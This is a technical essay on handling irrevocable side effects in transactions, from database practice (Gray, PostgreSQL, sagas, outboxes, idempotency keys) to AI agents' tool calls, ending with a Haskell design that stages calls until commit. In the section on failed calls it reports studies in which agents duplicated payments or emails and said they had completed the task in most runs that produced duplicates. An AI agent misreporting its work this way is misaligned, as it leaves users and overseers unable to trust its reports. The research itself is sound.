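Zhou and colleagues compare their method, atomic deferral, with xCalls and say that xCalls requires changes to the operating system, but Volos and colleagues built it without any. A more important difference is that atomic deferral works with hardware transactions as well as software ones, because it makes system calls after the transaction commits. Compensation has to make them before the commit, and the processors of 2017 aborted any transaction that made a system call, so programs could not use compensation in hardware transactions.

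## How databases handle effects outside the database

Database designers faced the problem of irrevocable actions before STM existed, because a bank's transaction may have to pay out cash as well as change a balance. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions in a transaction into three kinds:

| Kind | Gray's examples | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | writing to a temporary file | the system can ignore the action |
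| Protected | updating a database record | the system must undo the action |
| Real | operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing | the system cannot undo the action |

Gray also counted the commit as a real action, because once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can alter its effects. An employer that has underpaid someone, for example, corrects the error by making another payment.

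To undo protected actions, the database keeps a log of old and new values in storage that survives a crash. Gray compared this log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but this did not revive the Minotaur he had killed, just as the log cannot undo actions on objects that are not protected.

Gray's rule for real actions is to defer them until commit:

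1. When the transaction asks for a real action, the system writes a numbered entry in the log and does nothing else.
2. To commit, the system writes a commit record to the log.
3. It then goes through the entries and performs the actions for the first time.
4. If a crash interrupts step 3, the system goes through the entries again after restarting. The numbers allow it to discard actions that have already happened.

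Unlike the in-memory queue in Haskell, this log survives a crash, so the system can still perform an action it has committed to. But the numbers help only if the system reliably records what has happened. If a cash dispenser pays out and loses power before anything records the payment, it may pay out again.

### What PostgreSQL does not roll back

A sequence in PostgreSQL, an open-source database, is a counter that supplies numbers, usually to identify the rows of a table. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a transaction that aborts does not return its number to the sequence. If a transaction takes number 1001 and aborts, the next transaction gets 1002, and no row ever has number 1001.

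If PostgreSQL returned a transaction's sequence number on abort, other transactions would have to wait for theirs until that transaction finished. PostgreSQL's developers preferred to allow gaps, so in Gray's terms the counter is unprotected. A business that must number its invoices without gaps can't use a sequence. Schröder's box office made the opposite choice, making other sales wait so that unused ticket numbers stayed available.

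A crash can cause the reverse problem, a repeated number. If the sequence's new position had not reached permanent storage, the database may supply 1001 again after restarting. This does no harm inside the database, because nothing else from the unfinished transaction survives there. But if the program has already emailed 1001 to a customer as a booking reference, the next customer may get the same one. PostgreSQL's developers therefore tell programmers to commit before using a number outside the database.

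PostgreSQL's notifications follow Gray's rule for real actions. `NOTIFY` sends a short message to every connected program that has asked to receive it. As PostgreSQL's *NOTIFY* explains, the server can't "take back" a sent message, so it holds each one until the transaction commits and discards it if the transaction aborts. Messages from different transactions arrive in the order the transactions committed.

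The server stores waiting messages in a queue, which can hold 8 GB in a standard installation. If the queue is full, a transaction that has used `NOTIFY` fails at commit. This failure is safer than the one in xCalls, where a message could fail after its transaction had committed.

### Who runs the transaction again

An STM runtime can re-execute an aborted transaction because it has the whole block of code, whereas a database server usually has only the SQL statements that a program has sent it.

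PostgreSQL leaves re-execution to the program. At its two strictest transaction isolation levels, the server may abort a transaction with error code 40001. The program must then start the transaction again and, according to PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling*, rerun "all logic that decides which SQL to issue". PostgreSQL does not do this automatically because the server could not guarantee a correct result.

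Suppose a program reads a balance of £200, subtracts £50 in its own code, and sends the server a statement that sets the balance to £150. Meanwhile, another transaction deposits £30, so the server aborts the first one. If the server repeated only that statement, it would set the balance to £150 and wipe out the deposit. The correct balance is £180, but the server can't redo the subtraction because it happened in the program's code.

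The server can fail to recognise a conflict. Two programs may each read the existing keys in a table, choose the same unused key and try to insert it. The second program gets a duplicate-key error, because the server can't detect that the choice depended on what the program had read. Retrying the transaction would help here, but the same error can also mean a lasting fault, so the programmer has to decide whether to retry.

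PostgreSQL's documentation did not always include the advice to rerun the program's own logic, and not just the same SQL, after a serialization failure. Riggs pointed out this omission to the other developers in *Documenting when to retry on serialization failure*. CockroachDB, another database, first retries a transaction on the server without involving the program, and reports an error to the program if that fails, according to its maker, Cockroach Labs. Repeating the statements is sound only if the program has not yet used their results to decide what to send next.

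Other systems have the programmer put the whole transaction in a function and pass it to a client library, the part of the database software that runs inside the program. The library can then rerun the deciding logic too. The loop in FoundationDB's *Developer Guide* works like this, with `body` standing for the programmer's function:

```python
while True:
    try:
        body(tr)
        tr.commit().wait()
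        return
    except fdb.FDBError as error:
        tr.on_error(error).wait()
```

If the commit fails because of a conflict, `on_error` resets only the transaction, `tr`, and the loop calls `body` again. If `body` adds 1 to an ordinary variable or sends an email, it does so on every attempt.

MongoDB's client libraries have a similar loop. Their specification, *Convenient API for Transactions*, requires library developers to document that the function may run several times and that side effects are a risk. It limits re-execution to 120 seconds but doesn't limit the number of attempts. Even a write to MongoDB is outside the transaction unless the programmer passes it the right session object.

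The specification also describes how catching an error inside the function can cause repeated retries. Suppose the function emails a customer and then inserts a record whose key already exists. The error aborts the transaction on the server. If the function catches the error and continues, the library tries to commit the aborted transaction, gets an error marked as temporary, and runs the function again, with the same result. The customer gets an email on every pass. The specification calls this an infinite loop, although its own time limit should end it after two minutes.

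### A written rule compared with a type

Firebase's *Transactions and batched writes*, the guide to Google's Cloud Firestore database, warns that a transaction function might run more than once and should not modify the application's state. Nothing enforces this. Haskell's `atomically` accepts only a value of type `STM a`, but Firestore's `runTransaction` accepts an ordinary function, including this one in JavaScript:

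```javascript
const balance = await runTransaction(db, async (transaction) => {
  const account = await transaction.get(accountRef);
  const newBalance = account.data().balance - 50;
  transaction.update(accountRef, { balance: newBalance });
  await sendEmail("Your balance is " + newBalance);
  return newBalance;
});
```

If a deposit arrives at the wrong moment, the customer gets two emails with different balances instead of one with the right balance. A programmer testing the code alone would probably never see this, because nobody else would be changing the account. The fix is to move the `sendEmail` line below the whole call and use `balance`, which comes from the attempt that committed. Firebase recommends passing results out of the function this way, much as a Haskell transaction can return an action.

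A type checker does not by itself keep outside effects out of transactions. Google's Firestore library for Go accepts any function that takes a transaction and returns an error value, even if the function also sends email. According to a comment in the library's code, the function "should usually be idempotent".

That advice is weaker than Firebase's, because an idempotent function can still leave behind an effect from an aborted attempt. Firebase's rule also prevents this if programmers follow it. Haskell's types do too, but a written rule lets programmers make harmless exceptions, such as printing a line while debugging.

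### When the outcome of a commit is unknown

An STM transaction commits inside the program, so a surviving thread receives the result of the commit. A program that uses a database usually has to send its commit request over a network. If the connection then fails, the request may never have arrived, or the database may have committed and the reply been lost. EnterpriseDB's *Traceable commit for PostgreSQL 10* (2017) calls this outcome "indeterminate" for the program.

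Suppose an account holds £200, and a program loses its connection while committing a £50 deposit. The balance should be £250. Without knowing what happened, the program has no safe choice unless it can recognise a repeated deposit:

| What the program does | If the first attempt committed | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | £250 | £200 |
| Runs the transaction again | £300 | £250 |
| Runs it again with an identifier for the deposit | £250 | £250 |

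When the outcome of a commit is unknown, FoundationDB's usual loop runs the function again, so it may apply the deposit twice. MongoDB's loop resends only the commit request, which is safer because the request refers to the same transaction. A report on MongoDB's issue tracker describes how a loop that programmers write themselves could still spend the same money twice by rerunning a whole transaction that had already succeeded.

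A program that loses its connection to the database can also check whether its transaction committed. PostgreSQL 10 added the function `txid_status` for this purpose. The program gets the transaction's ID before it commits and saves the ID with the unfinished work. After reconnecting, it uses the ID to look up whether the transaction committed, aborted or is still in progress. The database eventually discards this information, so a program that waits too long can't determine the outcome this way.

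Checking a saved transaction ID with `txid_status()` may also give the wrong answer after a server crash. In the mailing-list thread *Is txid_status() actually safe?*, a developer doubted that the documented use was ever safe. A crash test run under modified conditions had failed because the server issued ID 511 both before and after restarting. A program that saved the ID before the crash could then get the outcome of a different transaction.

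### A deposit with an idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the receiver ignore repeats, like the salvo number in the missile example. FoundationDB's guide uses one for a bank deposit. In outline, its function is:

```python
@fdb.transactional
def deposit(tr, account, deposit_id, amount):
    if deposit_exists(tr, account, deposit_id):
        return
    record_deposit(tr, account, deposit_id, amount)
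    add_to_balance(tr, account, amount)
```

The first line makes the library run the function in its usual loop. Suppose the program creates the key `D42` and then calls `deposit`. The first attempt finds no record of `D42`, so it writes one, adds £50 to the balance and commits, but the reply gets lost. The library runs the function again, and this time it finds `D42` and returns, so the balance stays at £250.

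The record and the new balance commit together, so if the first attempt did not commit, the database contains neither the record nor the £50, and the second attempt adds both. As with the salvo number, the program must create the key before the first attempt.

Microsoft's *Handling transaction commit failures* suggests a related method. Each transaction adds a row to a tracking table. If the connection fails during the commit, the program looks for the row and reruns the transaction only if the row is missing. But EnterpriseDB notes that the server may not have noticed the lost connection, so the first transaction could still be in progress and commit just after the check. FoundationDB's function makes the check inside the transaction. If the first attempt commits after the second has checked, the second can't commit because its read is out of date.

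Keys also take up space and time. FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency* gives the example of a transaction that only adds 1 to a counter, where recording a key roughly doubles the work. The program then needs another transaction to delete the key, and if it crashes first, the key stays in the database. FoundationDB has an option that manages keys automatically, but it is experimental, and two other errors can still leave the outcome unknown.

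A payment service can use the same method if it records the key and the payment together. If a service doesn't accept keys, the program may be able to put one in the effect itself. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a program posts a report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a hidden marker that identifies the report. If the request times out, the program can search for the marker and post again only if it is absent. This works for one program at a time, but two programs could both search, find nothing and post.

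### Two-phase commit

The UT Austin slides point out that a program's transaction does not extend to a remote service. A failure can therefore leave "an effect with no record, or a record with no effect". Two-phase commit avoids this when every system involved supports the same protocol. Suppose a program moves £50 from an account in one database to an account in another:

1. A coordinator asks both databases to prepare to commit.
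2. Each database makes sure that it can commit, saves what it needs in permanent storage, and votes yes or no. After voting yes, it can no longer abort by its own decision.
3. If both vote yes, the coordinator records the decision and tells them to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort.

The serious failure occurs when the coordinator crashes after both databases have voted yes. Neither database can safely commit on its own, because it has no record of the other's vote, or safely abort, because the coordinator may already have sent the other a commit message. Both must hold their locks until the decision reaches them. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that a transaction that conflicts with a prepared one may be unable to make progress until the prepared one finishes, however often the program retries it.

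A prepared database is like an irrevocable transaction waiting for a bank's reply, because it can no longer abort on its own. Gray writes that the protocol is meant to minimise the time spent in this state. The protocol can't eliminate the state.

Two-phase commit also adds a round of messages to every transaction, and the outside system has to support the prepare step. An ordinary mail server can't hold a message until the transaction commits and guarantee that it will send it then. Even within PostgreSQL, a transaction that has used `NOTIFY` can't be prepared for two-phase commit.

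### The transactional outbox

An outbox is a database table of messages waiting to go out. It applies Gray's rule for real actions using only ordinary database features. A program that marks an order as paid and sends a receipt might use this SQL:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 42;
INSERT INTO outbox (id, message)
  VALUES ('receipt-42', 'Thank you for your payment');
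NOTIFY outbox;
COMMIT;
```

The receipt then goes out in four steps:

1. The transaction commits the order's new status and the message together. If it aborts, the database keeps neither.
2. A separate program, the relay, reads the message from the table. The notification tells it to look, and if it was disconnected at the time, it still finds the row later.
3. The relay sends the message.
4. The relay deletes the row or marks it as sent.

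If the relay crashes between steps 3 and 4, it finds the same row after restarting and sends the receipt again. Reversing those steps could lose the receipt instead, as with the worker thread's queue. Designers usually prefer possible duplicates to lost messages, and they give every message an identifier so the receiver can ignore repeats. If the customer's mail system doesn't check identifiers, the customer may get two receipts.

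The identifier also helps if the outcome of the commit is unknown. If `id` must be unique in the outbox table and the program reruns a transaction that had already committed, the `INSERT` fails and the second attempt aborts, so the table still contains only one receipt.

A transaction that defers a request, through an outbox or in any other way, can't use the reply. A program that books a flight this way needs a second transaction to store the seat number, or to correct the first transaction if the airline refuses the booking.

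### Sagas

A booking for a whole trip may take days and involve several companies. Holding locks all that time would block other work and cause more deadlocks. Gray estimated that the frequency of deadlocks rises with the square of the number of active transactions and the fourth power of their size. In 1981, the largest banks and airlines had about 100 transactions active at any instant. If they had 10,000 of the same size, deadlocks would be 10,000 times as frequent.

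Gray's suggestion was to split the trip into smaller transactions that commit separately. Each would record in a log which compensating transaction could reverse it, and with what details. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed a similar idea in 1987 and called such a sequence a saga. With `T` for a transaction and `C` for its compensation, a saga of three transactions can end in any of these ways:

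```text
T1 T2 T3          everything succeeds
T1 T2 C2 C1       T3 fails
T1 C1             T2 fails
```

If `T1` fails, nothing needs compensation. Booking a trip is also the example in *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, which explains that designers first used sagas to stop long transactions from delaying short ones in a single database. For a trip, the steps might be:

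1. Book the hotel and record how to cancel it.
2. Book the car and record how to cancel it.
3. Book the flight.
4. If the flight is unavailable, cancel the car and then the hotel.

Suppose the flight is unavailable and the hotel's booking system is down when the saga tries to cancel the room. The customer has a hotel room and no flight until the cancellation succeeds. The saga has to keep retrying, so the list of cancellations must survive a crash and each cancellation must be safe to repeat.

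Other transactions can see and use each step's result before the saga finishes, so compensation can't simply restore old values. If a saga adds £50 to a £200 balance and another customer then withdraws £30, the balance is £220. Restoring the old £200 would erase the withdrawal. Subtracting £50 leaves the correct balance of £170. Gray wrote that this works for additions and subtractions because their order doesn't matter, but that nobody knew how widely the method would apply.

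A saga can't roll back past a step that has no compensation. If the flight is non-refundable, the program should book it after the hotel and the car, which it can still cancel if the flight booking fails. After the flight, the saga can only go forward, so the remaining steps should be ones that will eventually succeed if retried, such as emailing the itinerary. Garcia-Molina and Salem called this forward recovery. The program resumes from a saved point and finishes the saga instead of compensating for it.

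This ordering protects only one such step. If the trip also includes a non-refundable concert ticket, the program may buy either the flight or the ticket and then be unable to buy the other. Suppose the flight is unavailable 2% of the time and the concert 10% of the time, independently. Buying the flight first leaves the customer with a useless flight in 9.8% of cases (0.98 × 0.10), while buying the concert ticket first leaves a useless ticket in 1.8% (0.90 × 0.02). If the two cost about the same, the program should therefore start with the purchase more likely to fail, but it can't eliminate the risk unless one of the sellers will hold a reservation.

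When no compensation was possible, Gray proposed as a last resort that the compensating transaction send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". He conceded that this might not seem very satisfying, but thought it better than the entirely manual process then in common use, because the system would at least have recorded what it had done and what still needed undoing.

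## Whether the argument for the ban applies to agents

The case for Haskell's ban doesn't depend on anything peculiar to memory or threads. For an agent, it runs as follows:

1. The agent, or the software that runs it, re-executes parts of its work.
2. Re-execution repeats the effects of those parts, or leaves behind the effects of attempts that never committed.
3. Nobody can undo some of these effects.
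4. Developers should therefore keep irrevocable tool calls out of any part of the work that may run again.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a less restrictive remedy would not work. Idempotency keys, compensation and irrevocable transactions are all alternatives to a ban, so anything that makes them less reliable for agents strengthens the argument for one.

### How agents come to repeat their work

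An agent that sends a request and gets no reply may send it again. According to *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for business software, a model may also repeat a call because the result was ambiguous or because the record of the first call has dropped out of its context, the limited amount of text it can work from. The software between the model and the service may also resend a request without the model receiving any notice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* reports tests of agents on simulated services, such as billing and email, with deliberately introduced faults. When client software automatically retried failed requests up to three times, the share of these runs that finished the task without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%.

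Agents also repeat work when they resume after a pause. LangGraph pauses a step by throwing an exception out of it, so it has no record of which line to return to and restarts the step from the top. Suppose a step emails a customer and then asks a manager to approve a refund. The email goes out once before the question and again after the answer. If the step keeps asking until it gets a valid answer, two invalid answers followed by a valid one result in four emails. The request for approval, which is meant to make the agent safer, causes these repeats even though nothing has failed. LangChain tells developers to put such effects after the pause or in a separate step, and to make any effect before the pause idempotent.

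Google gives a similar warning for its Agent Development Kit, another framework for building agents. If tools A and B succeed and the agent fails while running C, the framework restores the results of A and B and runs C again. It guarantees that each tool runs at least once, but a tool may run more than once. The documentation gives purchases as a case where developers must add their own check for repeated runs.

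Some agents try several plans in parallel and keep the best, much as `orElse` keeps one of two alternatives. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that the losing branches may already have made real tool calls. If three branches each reserve a hotel room, the traveller ends up with two extra rooms. Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose in *Agentic Transaction* that competing agents run in separate virtual environments. This keeps their file changes apart, but it can't recall an email that one of them has sent.

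Finally, a user can rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and let it continue from there. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that later model calls and requests to outside services "fire again and may return different results". *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent choose a checkpoint itself when it is stuck. The system restores the files in the agent's workspace, but not anything the agent has changed through a network request.

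All this makes re-execution a normal feature of agent software, though none of these sources measures how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Which work runs again

Agent software doesn't have to repeat everything when it retries. LangGraph skips the steps before the checkpoint, and AgentRewind restores earlier model replies and tool results from its log without making the calls again. The argument therefore applies only to work done since the last saved result, and developers can reduce the amount of such work by saving more often.

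Some risk of repeating an effect remains. LangChain notes that if a step fails after causing an effect but before finishing, running it again can repeat the effect. The outbox relay had the same gap between sending a receipt and marking it as sent. Rewinding is a separate problem because its purpose is to abandon finished work, along with any effects it had.

Agents can make errors that nobody can undo. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as customer service for a phone company. Before testing whether any model could repair the errors, they looked for repairs themselves. They repaired 57 and proved from the simulation's code that 15 were beyond repair. The other 57 remained uncertain. The sample doesn't show how common irreparable errors are, but it does show that they arise without anyone planting them.

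### When most of the work is outside calls

Haskell programmers can work under a ban on all input and output in transactions because most of their code is pure. An agent asked to rebook a flight makes tool calls to read the booking, search for alternatives, check the fare rules, pay and email the customer. Under Haskell's rule, a transaction could contain only the model's reasoning between these calls, so a total ban is unworkable for agents. Microsoft's team had much the same difficulty with ordinary .NET code.

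A ban on irrevocable calls alone would allow far more tool calls than a broader ban. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to it to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

That figure has several weaknesses. Claude saw each call in isolation and couldn't always tell whether it was real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where many actions are edits to files. Tasks with many calls also count for more in the sample.

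A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irrevocable, the chance that a task of n calls contained at least one would be

1 − 0.992ⁿ.

The chance that a task contains at least one irrevocable call is about 8% for 10 calls, 33% for 50 and 55% for 100. In reality, irrevocable calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so fewer tasks would contain one, but those tasks might contain several. In many of them, the irrevocable call is the purpose of the task. If the task is to send an email, a developer can keep that step out of the part that may run again, but the agent still has to send the email.

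The large share of outside calls therefore rules out a total ban, but not a narrower ban on irreversible calls. The narrower ban still misses some harm. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the ban allows the extra charge because it is reversible, but the customer is short of money until the refund arrives. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts such cases as duplicates for this reason.

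### Observing the world partway through

Haskell's ban covers reading from the outside world as well as writing to it. An agent can't work under that restriction, because it often chooses its next action based on what the last one returned.

An agent can repeat most of its reads without harm. Reading a character from the keyboard removes it from the input, but an agent can look up the same fare twice. The danger is that the answer goes out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent finds a fare of £180 on Friday and asks a manager to approve it. By the time the manager replies on Monday, the fare is £240. LangChain advises developers to have the agent read prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, before acting on them.

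Checking the fare again before buying amounts to STM's validation, except that the developer has to write the check. It is also weaker, because the airline can change the fare between that check and the purchase. To keep the agent from paying a changed fare, the airline would have to accept an order that is valid only at the stated price.

Harris thought it made no sense to ask a person a question inside a transaction. Agents routinely ask people questions during a task, so their developers end one unit of work before the question and start another after the answer. For approvals handled in a separate system, LangChain recommends submitting the job and saving its identifier in one step, then waiting in another. When the agent resumes, it checks that job's status instead of submitting a new one. A task built this way resembles a saga more than a single transaction, and the ban has to apply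 to each unit separately.

The hardest case is an irrevocable call whose reply the agent needs. Mohammadi and colleagues' system holds an email until the task commits and tells the agent that the email is queued. That reply is enough for an email, but not for a non-refundable ticket whose seat number the agent needs for its next step. The developer can end the repeatable part of the task just before the purchase, make the call once, save the reply and start a new repeatable part. The agent can then abandon later work, but it can't undo the purchase.

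An agent's need to observe results therefore weakens the argument for treating a whole task as one transaction with all its irrevocable calls at the end, but not the argument for keeping each of those calls out of the parts of the task before and after it.

### Requests that change when the model is asked again

An STM runtime runs the same code on every attempt, so in Haskell a second attempt can differ from the first only if the shared data has changed. When an agent retries, its model can write a different request even if nothing has changed, because its output is usually partly random.

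This undermines a common way of making requests idempotent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a system that computes the idempotency key from the request:

```text
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it almost always changes when the data changes. The payload is the content of the request. Suppose the first attempt emails "Your £50 refund is on its way" and the retry emails "We have refunded your £50". The two payloads give different keys, so the mail service sends both emails. Even an identical request gets a new key if the retry falls into the next time period, or "bucket".

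*Agent-First Tool API* avoids the wording problem by computing the key from selected fields. For a support ticket, these might be the customer and the order number, so rewording the description doesn't change the key. By default, the proposal treats matching keys as repeats for 24 hours. If the customer reports a second, unrelated fault with the same order in that time, the tool returns the first ticket instead of creating another. Someone has to decide, for every tool, which fields make two requests the same.

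Letting the model supply the key works surprisingly well. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault once every service accepted them, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In runs where the original request was delayed, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key did. Two other retries used a new key that the model had made up, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates.

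*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key when they retry. The prompt told three OpenAI models that a call had timed out and that repeating it with its original key was safe. With no other key in view, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in all 40 trials. When the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the original in only 10. With the label "Alternative key string", it did so in 39. The first label more or less suggests using the wrong key, and the other two models, Sol and Terra, never made this mistake under any label. Still, a developer can avoid the risk by having ordinary code store the key and attach it to every retry.

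The problem also occurs outside such tests. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks. They explain that an agent restored from a checkpoint tends to write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new.

Another remedy is to store the model's replies and reuse them. The Temporal system lets programs continue after a crash by replaying a record of what they did. According to Temporal's *Google ADK integration*, the integration runs each model call and tool call as a separate managed step and makes the rest of the agent's software deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same steps. After a crash, the agent can then return to the point where it stopped with its earlier requests unchanged.

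Replaying the old replies works after a crash but not after a rewind, because a user who rewinds an agent wants a different plan, and replay would reproduce the failed one. If the first plan booked one hotel and the new plan books another, the first booking is left over from an abandoned attempt. No idempotency key can help, because the two bookings are different requests.

In the earlier calculation, re-execution with probability 0.2 led to 250 extra emails per 1,000 tasks. If the model writes a request unlike any earlier one in a tenth of re-executions, a key computed from the request still lets 25 of those emails through. A key stored outside the model would stop these too if the new request has the same purpose, but not if the plan has changed. Because models can change their requests and plans when they retry, keys are a weaker alternative to the ban, and the argument for the ban is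 stronger.

### Not knowing whether a call succeeded

A failed attempt in STM is guaranteed to have changed nothing, but an agent whose call has timed out can't tell whether the call took effect. A program that loses its database connection during a commit has the same problem.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if the agent has proof that the first request ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key will do nothing new. A search that finds no sign of the first request satisfies neither condition.

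*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* contains a proof that checking can't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a service doesn't accept keys, an agent's request times out, and the agent always finishes its task within 10 minutes if the request was lost. Compare two situations:

1. The request was lost. To finish the task, the agent must send it again within 10 minutes.
2. The request is stuck in a queue and will take effect after 20 minutes. Until then, every check gives the same answer as in the first situation, so the agent again sends a second request within 10 minutes. Both requests then take effect.

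If the agent always finishes within time T when its request is lost, and new records take time λ to become visible, then a request delayed by more than T + λ produces a duplicate. Waiting prevents this duplicate only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs.

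The strongest models in these tests checked before repeating a call, but whether checking helped depended on the kind of fault. They caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs when the request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, and in 56% when the request was still on its way. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

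Being able to look up a write could make duplicates more likely. These models duplicated 28% of the non-idempotent writes they could look up reliably, but only 13% of those they couldn't look up at all. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in the simulation.

This uncertainty strengthens the argument by making re-execution more dangerous than it is in STM, where the runtime never repeats a committed transaction. It also limits the remedy. Moving a call outside the repeatable part stops the software from repeating it automatically, but the call can still time out, and somebody then has to find out whether it worked before deciding what to do next. The agent's own report is a poor guide, because in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

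### Attempts that the model remembers

Starting each attempt from scratch works for STM because a rerun usually succeeds for a reason outside the transaction, such as another thread finishing its work. But an agent that fails because of a bad plan may follow the same plan again if it returns to the same point with the same information.

AgentRewind therefore adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the restored context. The summary includes ideas that turned out to be wrong and alternatives worth trying. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with two models. With both models, it completed more tasks than either an agent that simply carried on or one that restarted from the beginning with notes on its earlier attempts.

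Sun and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. Their system keeps the history of failed attempts out of the agent's memory so that mistakes don't spread to later work. But it passes on feedback about why an attempt failed, so even here the next attempt starts with some information from the failed one.

An agent's memory can reduce the harm from re-execution. If an agent pays an invoice and then rewinds, a note that the invoice is paid may stop it from paying again. Erasing the memory while the payment stands is the most dangerous combination, because the agent returns to a point where paying is the obvious next step. STM never creates this combination when a transaction changes only program memory, because it discards the writes together with the record of them.

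Memory can also carry information out of an attempt that should have been completely undone. Suppose an agent holds a seat under reference H731, then abandons the plan and releases the seat. If its summary of the attempt mentions H731, the next attempt may include the reference in an email to the customer. Haskell, in a limited way, also lets an exception carry a value out of an aborted transaction, but the runtime first checks that the value came from consistent data, whereas an agent's summary is not checked this way.

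Remembering an attempt thus gives an agent some protection against duplicates, so on that point the argument for the ban is a little weaker for agents than for STM. The protection is much weaker than STM's guarantee because it depends on the model writing an accurate note and acting on it, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it for a payment. The leftover reference strengthens the argument for the ban, because undoing the outside action isn't enough if the agent still remembers its result.

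### When the wrong plan commits

Suppose the programmer of the missile example types `n < k` instead of `n > k`. The transaction reads consistent values, passes validation and returns `launchMissiles` as an action, which the program performs once, after the commit. The program follows every rule for irrevocable actions but still launches the missiles when it shouldn't.

A transaction can commit and still be a mistake. In ordinary programs, people look for such mistakes by reading and testing the code before it runs. An agent chooses its actions during the task, so nobody can review the whole plan in advance.

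Chen gives the example of an agent investigating a system failure that reads log files that happen to contain a secret access key, then posts a summary to a team's chat channel. Each step looks like a reasonable part of the job, but together they can expose the key. Holding back the message until the task finishes doesn't prevent this, because the agent still sends it at the end.

Chen's system therefore commits only if the outside effects are still on hold, the local changes are still reversible, and the task as a whole fits the user's intentions, the agent's authority and the system's policies. STM has close equivalents of the first two conditions in its log, but nothing like the third. Mohammadi and colleagues leave that judgement to developers, who can add a check before the commit. Sun and colleagues do check results, partly by asking a model to reflect on them, but a model that misinterpreted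 the user's request may do so again during the review.

Mistaken actions are hard to catch because they usually succeed. In *SecondChance*, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and gets a message that the change worked. Dokme and colleagues restored the situation just after each of their 129 errors and had 12 models continue from there, though not every model faced every error. To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, leave everything else intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, did this in 16% of its attempts without help and 27% with a repair plan. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or even where, made little difference overall.

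Agents that finished the task had not always dealt with the error. In one set of simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and some of those 40 left a duplicate payment.

Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 recorded runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. In 14 of them, the error was still fixable at the end. In nine others, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. For those nine errors, only a check before the call could have helped.

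## Separating irrevocable calls from the rest of an agent's plan

A developer can apply Haskell's split between `STM` and `IO` to an agent's tools. The agent's work becomes a plan that the software can safely rerun. The plan may read from the outside world and stage calls, which means adding them to a list to be made later. A single function runs the plan to its end and then makes the calls on the list.

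### A type for plans

In Haskell, the design needs three operations:

```haskell
look    :: Query a -> Plan a
stage   :: Call r -> Plan ()
runPlan :: TaskId -> Plan a -> IO a
```

A `Query a` is a request that only reads, while a `Call r` is a request that may change something and gets a reply of type `r`. `look` makes its request immediately and returns the answer to the plan. `stage` makes no request, so it returns the placeholder `()` instead of a reply. Asking the language model what to do next changes nothing outside, so it can also be a query, and the model can choose each step after seeing the results of earlier reads.

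The library provides no function from `IO a` to `Plan a`, just as Haskell provides no safe function from `IO a` to `STM a`. The compiler therefore rejects a plan that pays someone directly. `runPlan` works in four steps:

1. It looks for a saved list of calls under the task's identifier. If it finds one, it skips to step 4.
2. It runs the plan, which adds staged calls to a private list. If a read fails, it discards the list and runs the plan again.
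3. When the plan ends, it numbers the calls and saves the list in storage that survives a crash. This is the commit.
4. It makes the calls in order and marks each one as done. If a call fails, it repeats only that call, using the task's identifier and the call's number as the idempotency key.

Steps 3 and 4 follow Gray's rule for real actions in databases.

### A refund with direct and staged calls

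Suppose a customer has returned an item that cost £50. The agent has to read the order, compute the refund, pay it, email the customer and update the order's record. As a plan, the task is:

```haskell
refund :: OrderId -> Plan ()
refund order = do
  o <- look (getOrder order)
  let amount = amountDue o
  stage (pay (customer o) amount)
  stage (email (customer o) ("We are refunding £" ++ show amount))
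  stage (markRefunded order)
```

For order 42, the program performs `runPlan "refund-42" (refund 42)`. Now suppose that the orders database is briefly unavailable, so the update fails once. With direct calls, the agent's software responds by starting the task again:

| Step | Direct calls | Staged calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the order, which shows no refund | reads the order, which shows no refund |
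| 2 | computes £50 | computes £50 |
| 3 | pays £50 | stages the payment, email and update |
| 4 | emails the customer | saves the list |
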